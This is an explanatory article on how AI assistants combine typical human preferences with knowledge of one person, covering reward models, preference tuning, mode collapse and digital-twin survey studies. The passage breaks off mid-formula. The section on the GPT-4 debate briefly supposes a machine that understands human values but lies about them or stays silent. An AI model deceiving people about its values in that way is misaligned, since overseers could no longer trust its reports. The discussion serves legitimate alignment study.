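# Typical human preferences and knowledge of the individual in AI assistants

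## What an assistant must know about the person it serves

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as answering questions, drafting letters, comparing products and, increasingly, spending money. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to be useful. The person an assistant acts for is its *principal*. Principals rarely spell out everything they want, so the assistant has to fill in the rest from what its model learned in training about typical human preferences and from whatever it has learned about this one person.

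### One request, sorted

The gaps in an ordinary request are easy to see in travel booking. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a paper on choosing among options with several attributes, includes a sample request for round-trip flights for two adults from Chicago to New York for the weekend of 11 October 2025. The travellers want as much time in the city as possible, cannot leave before 12.30 pm if they go on the Friday, and would much rather fly non-stop. The request specifies the dates, the number of seats and the Friday cut-off, so an assistant can honour them without knowing anything about people in general or about these two travellers.

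Other wants go unstated because nearly everyone has them. The travellers want to arrive on the day they planned, to fly on the same plane, and not to pay $400 for a ticket on sale at $250. If they hadn't asked for a non-stop flight, an assistant could probably have guessed that they wanted one. Zijlstra and Faber (2024), at the Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis, found that people flying to and from the Netherlands clearly prefer to travel without a transfer. The preference is weaker on intercontinental trips, where a transfer adds relatively less to the journey, so an assistant has to know the conditions that affect even a typical preference.

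On other matters, people differ. YouGov (2025) asked 4,282 British adults which seat they typically prefer when flying alone. The Independent's *Older air passengers twice as likely to prefer aisle seat* reported that 53% chose the window, 35% the aisle and 2% the middle. Knowing what the average traveller prefers is enough to rule out the middle seat, but it is a poor guide to choosing between the window and the aisle. Similarly, a student may be glad of an overnight layover that saves $150, while a parent with a toddler may be appalled by it.

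A model's *generic prior* is what it expects a person to prefer before it knows anything about that person. A *principal-specific model* is any representation of one person's preferences, from a line in a memory file ("aisle seat, bad knee") to a separate trained network. *Personalization* means changing a response because of information about the particular user. When an assistant meets a new user, it has no choices to learn from yet, which engineers call a *cold start*, so it must rely on the generic prior for everything the request doesn't specify.

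The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what one expects before seeing a piece of evidence. The *posterior* is what one expects afterwards. Suppose an assistant expects a traveller to refuse an overnight layover, then finds two of them among her past bookings. It should now think she is more likely to accept one. How much more likely depends on how firm the prior was and how strong the evidence is. The bookings are weaker evidence if her employer may have made them. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. When there is little evidence about a person, a careful statistician pulls the estimate for that person back toward the population average, a practice called *shrinkage*.

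A model's default choices do not necessarily match those of the average human. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between rooms at 179 real New York hotels, using a prompt that did not describe the guest. On identical tasks, the mean booked price ranged from $247 a night with GPT-5.4 to $393 with Phi-4 Mini. Kireyev also estimated how much each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score, at a reference rate of $250 a night. Across the twenty models with usable estimates, the amount ranged from $68 to $1,071, compared with $0 to about $61 in the human studies he collected.

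The human figures come from studies with a different design, and nobody has yet given people the same tasks. The dollar amounts also depend on the wording of the prompt. A mild client persona raised one model's figure from $70 to $215. The prompt was also about what the model itself would choose, which is slightly different from what a guest would want. Still, when a user gives no guidance, a default like this determines which room the assistant books, so two users with identical wishes can pay very different prices because they use different assistants.

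### Four parts of an answer

"Typical" and "individual" need a sharper meaning before anyone can measure them. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, supply one in a study of language models that stand in for survey respondents. They split a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The *item mean* is the average human answer to a question. The *person signal* is one person's stable tendency to answer above or below average across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* is a person's stable deviation on one question, beyond that general tendency. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. *Noise* is the part of an answer that changes when the same person answers again.

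In this invented example, three travellers rate three things from 0 to 10. Each cell splits the stable rating into item mean, person signal and person-by-item signal, in that order.

| | Window seat | 7 am departure | Overnight layover that saves $150 | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 = 7 + 1 − 3 | 5 = 5 + 1 − 1 | 8 = 3 + 1 + 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 = 7 + 0 + 1 | 6 = 5 + 0 + 1 | 1 = 3 + 0 − 2 | 5 |
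| Chloe | 8 = 7 − 1 + 2 | 4 = 5 − 1 + 0 | 0 = 3 − 1 − 2 | 4 |
| Item mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The bottom row shows the item means. Ana's ratings average 6 and the overall average is 5, so her person signal is +1. For the layover, the item mean and her person signal together predict a rating of 4. Her stable rating is 8, and the 4-point difference is her person-by-item signal. A single answer can't show how much of a rating is noise, so someone has to ask her twice. If Ana rates the layover 9 in March and 7 in April, the noise around her stable 8 is +1 in March and −1 in April.

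An assistant that had only the item means would predict that Ana rates the layover 3, and would be wrong by 5 points. It would predict her rating of the early departure exactly. Ana is therefore an *atypical principal* on layovers and a typical one on departure times. The term describes a person only with respect to the matter at hand.

Learning that Ana is a generous rater hardly helps predict her ratings. Over the whole table, the squared errors of the item-mean prediction add up to 46. Adding everyone's person signal to the prediction reduces the total to 40, all of it person-by-item signal. These numbers are made up, but the imbalance is realistic. In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues estimated that the person-by-item signal had about 8.5 times the variance of the person signal.

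The person signal doesn't help an assistant choose between options. If Ana adds a point to every itinerary she rates, the gap between any two stays the same. Her choice depends on the difference in item means plus the difference in her person-by-item signals, with some noise.

### Comparisons, reward models and the average rater

Developers mostly teach assistants about human preferences through comparisons rather than ratings. An annotator sees a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. A *reward model* is a second model, trained on many such comparisons, that scores how good a response is; developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

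P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

When the two responses have equal scores, the probability that the annotator prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if A leads by 2. Only the difference between the scores matters, so they have no natural zero. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) defines the penalty for each example as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator preferred. The penalty is about 0.13 if that response was 2 points ahead and about 2.13 if it was 2 points behind, in which case training pushes the two scores toward the annotator's order.

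The formula has no term for who made the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as one of the method's assumptions, along with the idea that one number can sum up everything people care about in a response. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that annotators may favour an answer for its length or confident tone.

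The seat poll shows how pooling people's choices can misrepresent disagreement. If everyone who named window or aisle had supplied one comparison between the two, the window would win 53 times out of 88, or 60%, and the best-fitting scores would put it ahead by the natural logarithm of 53/35, about 0.41. The fitted model would then describe every traveller as leaning slightly toward the window and picking the aisle four times in ten. But most travellers may have a firm preference one way or the other, in which case the model would represent differences between people as indecision within each person. An assistant trained to maximise this score would book the window for everybody.

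Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, also objects that a model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who matches no individual annotator. Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the seat example, the same 60% could come from people who each waver between window and aisle or from people who each firmly prefer one.

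Researchers have proposed alternatives to the single score. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes several subpopulations, each with its own reward function, and treats an observed preference as a weighted mixture of them. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a fully principal-specific approach, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons.

A reward model scores a response given a prompt, and the prompt can describe the person. Even a pooled model may well score an aisle seat higher once the user has mentioned a bad knee. But it assumes that everyone who might type the same prompt has the same preferences.

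### Where the question comes from

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. In this field, the question of what an assistant must know about the person it serves grew out of a dispute over what "alignment" should cover. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, originally used "the alignment problem" for the task of building systems that share human values. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) adopted a narrower definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano later called this property *intent alignment* in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research.

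In Christiano's example, an assistant, A, believes that the person it serves, H, likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted, even though it was wrong about what that was. Alignment in his sense concerns an assistant's motives. Knowing everything about H would make A a better assistant, with fewer mistakes, but no more aligned. He grants that a broader definition, which also requires A to be right about what H wants, would be defensible. He likes it less because it brings in problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

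The narrower definition places the question of whether H prefers apples or oranges outside alignment, but leaves it unanswered. Christiano doesn't say where A's belief about apples came from. A may have guessed from what most shoppers buy, or misread something H once said. A well-meaning assistant needs some belief about what H wants whenever it acts, and it can't determine from good motives alone whether to rely on what most people prefer or on the evidence about H.

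How much an assistant must know about a person depends on how much it is trying to do for them. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. In ambitious value learning, an AI system learns a person's preferences over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death. In narrow value learning, it learns the person's current subgoals, for instance that they want to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The assistant in this example would get the day from the request, and almost everyone prefers not to inconvenience others. An ambitious learner would have to learn how this person weighs their own welfare against other people's, or which kinds of creatures they care about. People are uncertain and inconsistent on such matters, and Christiano doubts that there is always a unified "what I want".

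He also states the main worry about the narrow approach, which is that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, but might never use that ability if it only helps with recognisable subgoals. Part of his reply is that people have many clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding what they want. A machine could pursue these with all its ingenuity and keep consulting its users as circumstances change. The reply is striking here because the goals he lists are extremely generic.

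*What is narrow value learning?*, from a series of posts on value learning, instead defines the narrow kind as producing the behaviour people want within a limited domain. By that definition, an algorithm that infers someone's food preferences is very narrow, while one that infers their life goals is very general. Narrow preferences are not always generic, though. A taste for cilantro is very narrow, but knowing what the average person likes to eat may not help an assistant predict it.

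### Three answers

One answer is that an assistant can usually help people by knowing what most people prefer. Much of what makes a booking good or bad is the same for nearly all travellers, the request supplies most of the rest, and what remains is often minor. Survey evidence gives this view some support. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average answer predicted individuals' answers better than language models did when given a description of each person. But relying on averages can fail the same person repeatedly. Ana gets the wrong itinerary whenever a layover is on offer, however accurate the averages become.

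Some people hold that an assistant needs a model of the individual to help well, because a general description may contain little of what it needs. The Independent reported that 43% of people aged 65 and over prefer the aisle seat, against 22% of those aged 18 to 24. Despite this large difference between groups, an assistant still couldn't tell from age alone where a particular pensioner would like to sit. Her last five bookings would probably be more useful than her whole demographic profile.

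The remaining position is that an assistant should follow instructions and ask questions, rather than model anyone in depth. On Christiano's account of when to ask, which fits this position well, an aligned assistant would weigh how important the decision is to the person, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. As a rough rule, it should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, exceeds the annoyance of being interrupted. An assistant booking a flight therefore has much more reason to ask before buying a non-refundable ticket that includes a night in an airport than before choosing a seat.

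Asking about preferences well is a skill in itself. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on travel planning with simulated users who withheld their preferences at first and then only hinted at them. A user who wanted direct flights, for example, might mention a tightly packed schedule. Even the best models drew out fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and another language model played the users, so the figure doesn't show how well current assistants do with real people. Models did much better when they could offer several options instead of one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71. Part of that gain is automatic, because the scoring counted only the best option on the list. But a real user can also choose the itinerary she wants from a shortlist, even if the assistant never learns why she prefers it.

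Even an assistant that asks people what they want needs some expectations about them. It could ask a traveller hundreds of questions, but nobody would answer them all. It has to know already which preferences vary from person to person and which hardly do, so that it asks about the layover and not whether she wants to arrive on the right day.

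## How language models learn what people typically prefer

A language model acquires most of its generic prior in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which it only learns to predict the next piece of a text. People constantly write about what they want, so the model has to learn their preferences to predict well, even though nobody labels those preferences in the text.

### From predicting text to ranking answers

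The model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training applies the same logarithmic penalty used for a reward model to the probability of the token that actually follows. A token with a predicted chance of 50% adds 0.69 to the penalty, and one with a predicted chance of 1% adds 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual token slightly more probable, and repeats this for an enormous number of other tokens.

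Suppose a hotel review begins, "The staff were lovely, but the walls were so thin that we". The next words are much more likely to be "barely slept" than "slept beautifully". To predict this, a model has to encode in its parameters that thin walls let noise through, that guests want to sleep, and that "but" after a compliment usually introduces a complaint. It learns almost nothing from one review, but the same patterns appear in millions of reviews, advice columns and quarrels. A forum post that ends "so we paid extra for the direct flight" records a choice, and often the reasons for it. Complaints are especially useful for learning what people want but rarely say. For example, people write at length about an airline sending their luggage to the wrong city, though they rarely mention luggage that arrives as expected.

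To predict text well, a language model has to learn how people differ as well as what the average person is like. If a restaurant review opens with "As a vegetarian", the model has to change its predictions for the rest of the review. A pretrained model therefore learns something about many kinds of people, and about which words tend to reveal them. When the text has no such clue, the model has to spread its probabilities over everyone who might plausibly have written it.

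The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so researchers add their logarithms instead and call the total the answer's *log probability*. They can use it to rank possible answers to a question from most to least probable. For "What should I bring to a dinner party?", "a bottle of wine" will rank well above "a bag of flour".

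This ranks answers by how likely people are to write them, which matches what people prefer only as far as they write what they approve of. The ranking also depends on the question, so gravel ranks higher if someone asks for the worst thing to bring. Long answers have lower log probabilities than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often compare the average log probability per token.

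### What preference tuning leaves in place

The reward models described earlier come in after pretraining. When developers tune a language model to produce answers that score well, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the *base model*, the model as it was before this tuning. Otherwise it might drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution to this trade-off has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, take as their starting point:

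tuned(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r(x,y) is the reward for that answer. The number β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each answer by the total over all answers gives probabilities that add up to 1. Some papers divide the reward by β instead of multiplying, so a large β means a strong penalty in those papers. Training only approximates this solution.

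The base model's probability remains in the formula as a factor. Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, the second answer's reward is 1 point higher, and β is 1. The first answer keeps its weight of 0.8, and the second gets 0.2 × e, or about 0.54. Dividing by the total of 1.34 gives the second answer a probability of about 0.40. A 1-point lead means annotators prefer the second answer 73% of the time, yet the tuned model produces the first one more often.

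The second answer would need a reward lead of about 1.39 points (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2) to become as likely as the first. If the base model had given the second answer a probability of 0.001 and the first 0.8, the second would need a lead of 6.7 points. A larger β weakens the base model's influence. In the original example, the second answer's probability rises to 0.65 when β is 2 and 0.97 when β is 5. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

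The formula also works backwards. Given any two language models, even unrelated ones, one can treat the second as a tuned version of the first and calculate what reward would have turned the first into the second. In the example, the log probability of the second answer rose by 0.70 and that of the first fell by 0.30, so the implied reward is 1 point higher for the second answer, as it should be. Differences in log probability between two models are therefore an *implicit reward model*.

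### Freedom and love

So far we have treated the reward as a separate source of information about what people prefer. But developers normally build a reward model by further training an existing language model on comparisons, so the leanings that model picked up in pretraining may enter the formula a second time, through r. Christian and colleagues tried to measure this.

Earlier work compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

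For the new study, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Four started from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3 models. Each scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with wording variations such as "of all time" or "in the world". The words came from a dictionary that psychologists have validated for measuring two broad concerns. *Agency* covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success", "skills" and "capability", and *communion* covers relationships with others, with words like "love", "friends" and "relationships".

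When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call this a medium effect, though two bell curves that far apart still overlap by more than 80%.

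The difference is relative. Even the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33) among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity ran in the same direction for both questions. This is weak evidence of a difference in values, because a model that rated authority highly should be less likely to name it as the worst thing in the world. The model may score those words higher whatever the question.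 The agency and communion results did reverse, so they are more convincing evidence of a difference in values.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern earlier in training. They ranked 82 nouns from the first dictionary by the log probabilities of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The pattern appeared both in the pretrained versions and in the versions that Google and Meta had then tuned to follow instructions.

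They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Raw differences in log probability were unhelpful because they were largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Weighting each difference by the token's average probability in the two models solved this. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. When they compared the original pair on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they examined, and the gap generally grew with model size.

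More preference data might still remove the difference. The ten reward models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. So the researchers trained their own, starting from the same two small models and keeping every setting identical. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and used it to score the vocabulary again.

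With the Skywork data, the gap narrowed over the first four saved copies, then levelled off without closing. As the two models moved toward each other, the Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. Across the finished models, the gap depended on the amount of data and very little on its source. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap between Gemma and Llama.

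That figure may not carry over to other models. In an exploratory run, the researchers added Qwen2.5-3B, a model from Alibaba, which leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its difference from Llama did not shrink during training on Skywork and persisted at 106,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models also kept a large gap after other researchers trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the training method for that pair is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

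The study mostly concerns one-word answers to big questions, and the base models date from 2024. It doesn't show how much a preference for "Freedom" would affect a travel booking or a draft letter. But the controlled runs are good evidence that training on human comparisons doesn't overwrite what a model learned earlier. Two assistants trained on comparisons from the same annotators can still end up with different estimates of what people typically prefer.

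### Why tuned models give the common answer

Human ratings can also reinforce the base model's leanings directly, if people like text partly because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They point to psychological research finding that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

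r(x,y) = true usefulness + α × log base(y|x)

plus a noise term. The log probability under a base model stands in for how typical the text is, and α measures how much raters care about that.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using one large base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

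However, two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised response is probably easier to predict than a muddled one, so some of this apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text which a model samples to be improbable is often defective, although being hard to predict doesn't in itself make writing defective.

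Putting the biased reward into the formula for the tuned model changes the first factor from base(y|x) to base(y|x) raised to the power 1 + αβ. Any power above 1 shifts probability toward answers that were already probable. In the earlier example, suppose the second answer's 1-point advantage is in true usefulness. With an α of 0.57, its lower typicality reduces that advantage by 0.79 points. Its probability then rises from 0.20 to only about 0.24, instead of 0.40.

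The effect is larger when there are many equally good answers. Imagine ten coffee jokes of the same quality, one of which the base model tells 19% of the time and the others 9% each. If raters had no typicality bias, tuning would leave these proportions alone. With an α of 0.57, the familiar joke rises to 26% when β is 1, 66% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. Turning up β, which weakened the base model's hold when the reward was independent of it, now makes matters worse. (The estimate of α comes from averages per token in long responses, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism.)

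Zhang and colleagues show a tuned model giving the same joke all five times it is asked for one about coffee: the coffee files a police report because it "got mugged". Researchers call this *mode collapse*, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

Their remedy is to ask for several answers along with their probabilities, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Across poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time, by an automatic measure. Tuning evidently suppresses less common answers without erasing them. Asking for probabilities may not add much to asking for a list. When people rated the variety of the jokes from 1 to 4, separate requests scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93, and a request for a list with probabilities 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity*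 (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. For someone choosing a restaurant or a flight, either kind of list is more likely than a single recommendation to include something unusual.

Training doesn't inevitably narrow a model's range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided how often two independent answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the human population. On three large social surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After further training on enough real survey answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's,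 and training brought them closer to the human level too. Skobelev and colleagues also cite earlier research in which tuning on human feedback made summaries less diverse but had no meaningful effect on instruction following.

The extra training in that study used samples of people's answers, whereas a reward model learns which answer people prefer. A model that learns to imitate those samples gives minority answers in proportion to how many people give them. Maximising a reward does not require an assistant to preserve those proportions.

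### What the GPT-4 debate settled

By 2023, language models had learned enough about human preferences to revive an old argument in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had long warned that human values are too complex to write down. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it. A machine that grants exactly this wish might blow up the building and fling her out. The wisher also wants her alive and unburnt, along with many other things that nobody would think to mention.

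In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had largely overcome this difficulty. He focused on the *value identification problem*, his term for producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Anyone could also describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, whereas a machine might understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function".

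He claimed that MIRI's researchers had once expected it to be hard both to identify human values and to get a machine to pursue them, and that they should become more optimistic now that the first had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was now easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, including human values in a machine's model of the world is quite different from making them its goals. He had stressed that wishes are complex because a complicated goal is harder to give a machine, even for someone who can already describe it. GPT-4's good answers show that it can predict human judgements, which he considers the easy part.

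Others argued for a higher standard. Matthew Gray thought "pretty good" judgement would not be enough once a system became very capable and had great influence over the world. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, doubted that ordinary people could directly name something that a superintelligence could safely optimise. A function that agrees with human judgement in familiar cases may be wrong in strange ones, and a powerful optimiser is likely to find those cases. Barnett thought this unfairly changed the standard. Nobody needs superhuman moral insight to see that the mother should come out of the building alive, and MIRI's best-known examples were of that kind.

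Barnett complained that people kept rebutting the claim that MIRI expected machines not to understand human values, which he had explicitly disowned. A year later, he conceded that he had worded the post carelessly and restated its main point. Earlier writers had feared machines that would follow a flawed instruction rigidly to its extreme, he wrote, but language models usually follow instructions as the user intended.

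Barnett's argument about identification seems stronger for everyday requests. Pretraining on human text gives a model a usable sense of what most people would welcome or object to, and people can consult it in plain English. Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing values and pursuing them still holds, because a correct answer to a question about values doesn't establish what a system would pursue if it had more power. Typicality bias is a small example of this difference. Raters want useful answers, but training on their ratings also rewards familiar ones.

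Both sides were discussing values that nearly everyone shares, so the exchange does not establish what a particular individual wants. One participant objected that asking GPT-4 what is good solves no more of the problem than asking a stranger reached by dialling a random phone number. The stranger could adequately answer the question about the burning building, but would be little help in deciding whether Ana, the traveller who likes overnight layovers, should take one to save $150.

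Yudkowsky's essay is about one person's wishes. It refers to all the judgements that "you" would make, which a single brain contains. Barnett's test is agreement with ordinary humans in general. The difference is easy to overlook in the example of a mother in a fire, because almost anyone would make the same judgement.

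## How well the typical person predicts a particular one

Researchers can measure how well an accurate picture of people in general predicts a particular person. Most of the evidence comes from social science, where some hope language models can stand in for survey respondents. In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model with a prompt that describes one real person and asks for that person's answer to a new question. Comparing its answers with the person's own shows how much the description adds to what the model would have guessed about anyone.

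### The mega-study

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. Its 1,784 participants came from the panel behind *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The new studies covered other topics, such as sharing news articles, online privacy and hiring algorithms. Some used unpublished material, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

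For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the full record, about 128,000 characters, followed by the survey the person had just completed, with the answers removed. They repeated this with an empty persona and with a demographics-only persona, which contained 14 facts such as age, income and political party.

They scored the results in two main ways. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who answered higher than others have twins that also answered higher than other twins. They calculated it across people for each outcome, then averaged the results.

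| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with an empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With the empty persona, accuracy rises 88% of the way from random answers to the full record. Adding 14 demographic facts closes nearly all of the remaining gap, and hundreds of further answers add little. Personal information improves the correlation more than accuracy, but at 0.197 the correlation is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

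The preprint and the published article report the same accuracy figures for digital twins but compare the twins with different baselines, so their conclusions seem to disagree. The preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), describes the twins as no more accurate than demographics-only personas. That claim compares 0.748 with 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The published abstract calls the twins "only modestly more accurate" than the base model, and the news release, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, puts them slightly ahead of a generic persona. This later wording compares 0.748 with 0.734, a difference that is probably real but very small.

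The twins' answers also varied too little, with a lower standard deviation than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full-record twin's answers differed from its human's by an average of 0.252 of the scale, but from the empty persona's by only 0.175, so the twins' answers were closer to the model's defaults than to those of the people they represented.

Those defaults also didn't exactly match the average person. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer was about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Asking ten people would have given about as good an estimate of the human average. The twins were more trusting than their human counterparts and more accepting of hiring algorithms. Unlike the humans, they also answered factual questions about marketplace fees almost perfectly.

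### High accuracy with no knowledge of the individual

A prediction can score well without using any information about the individual. Suppose ten hotel guests rate how much a quiet room matters to them, from 1 to 7. One guest answers 4, two answer 5, four answer 6 and three answer 7. A program that predicts 6 for everyone is wrong by 0.7 points on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.7/6, or 0.88. Random answers would score 0.61 on average. The program does well because the guests mostly agree, but it can't identify the guest who answered 4, who might be happy with a cheaper, noisier room.

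Accuracy can also stay the same while a model gets better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

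Few researchers have checked for this problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use or propose language models as substitutes for human respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those tested whether predicting each question's average answer for everyone would have worked as well.

### How much of a deviation is stable

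Ahn and colleagues ran that test on four public datasets: the mega-study, Twin-2K-500, a survey on the 2016 American election, and a collection of 210 social science experiments. The item mean predicted best on all four, with a lead ranging from 1.1 points out of 100 on the mega-study to 2.9 on Twin-2K-500. For each prediction, they calculated the item mean from the other participants' answers only.

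The comparison shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence of insight into individuals. One could object that it is unfair to the model, which had no access to anyone's answers to the new questions. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left out a similar baseline for this reason. An assistant doesn't normally have survey answers either, so it must estimate what people typically prefer.

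To measure how well the predictions captured differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each item's mean human answer from both the human answers and the predictions, then correlated the remainders. They call the square of this correlation the *de-meaned R²*. It was 4.44% on the mega-study, 5.28% on Twin-2K-500, 10.77% on the election survey and 1.83% on the social science experiments. These values are small but reflect real information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%.

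It may seem odd that a model with some information about each person should lose to a prediction with none. Part of the explanation is how widely its answers vary. Take the variance of people's deviations from the item mean as 1, and suppose that the model's average answer to each question is exactly right. If the spread of its predictions is s times the human spread, and they have a correlation of r with people's deviations, then

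mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

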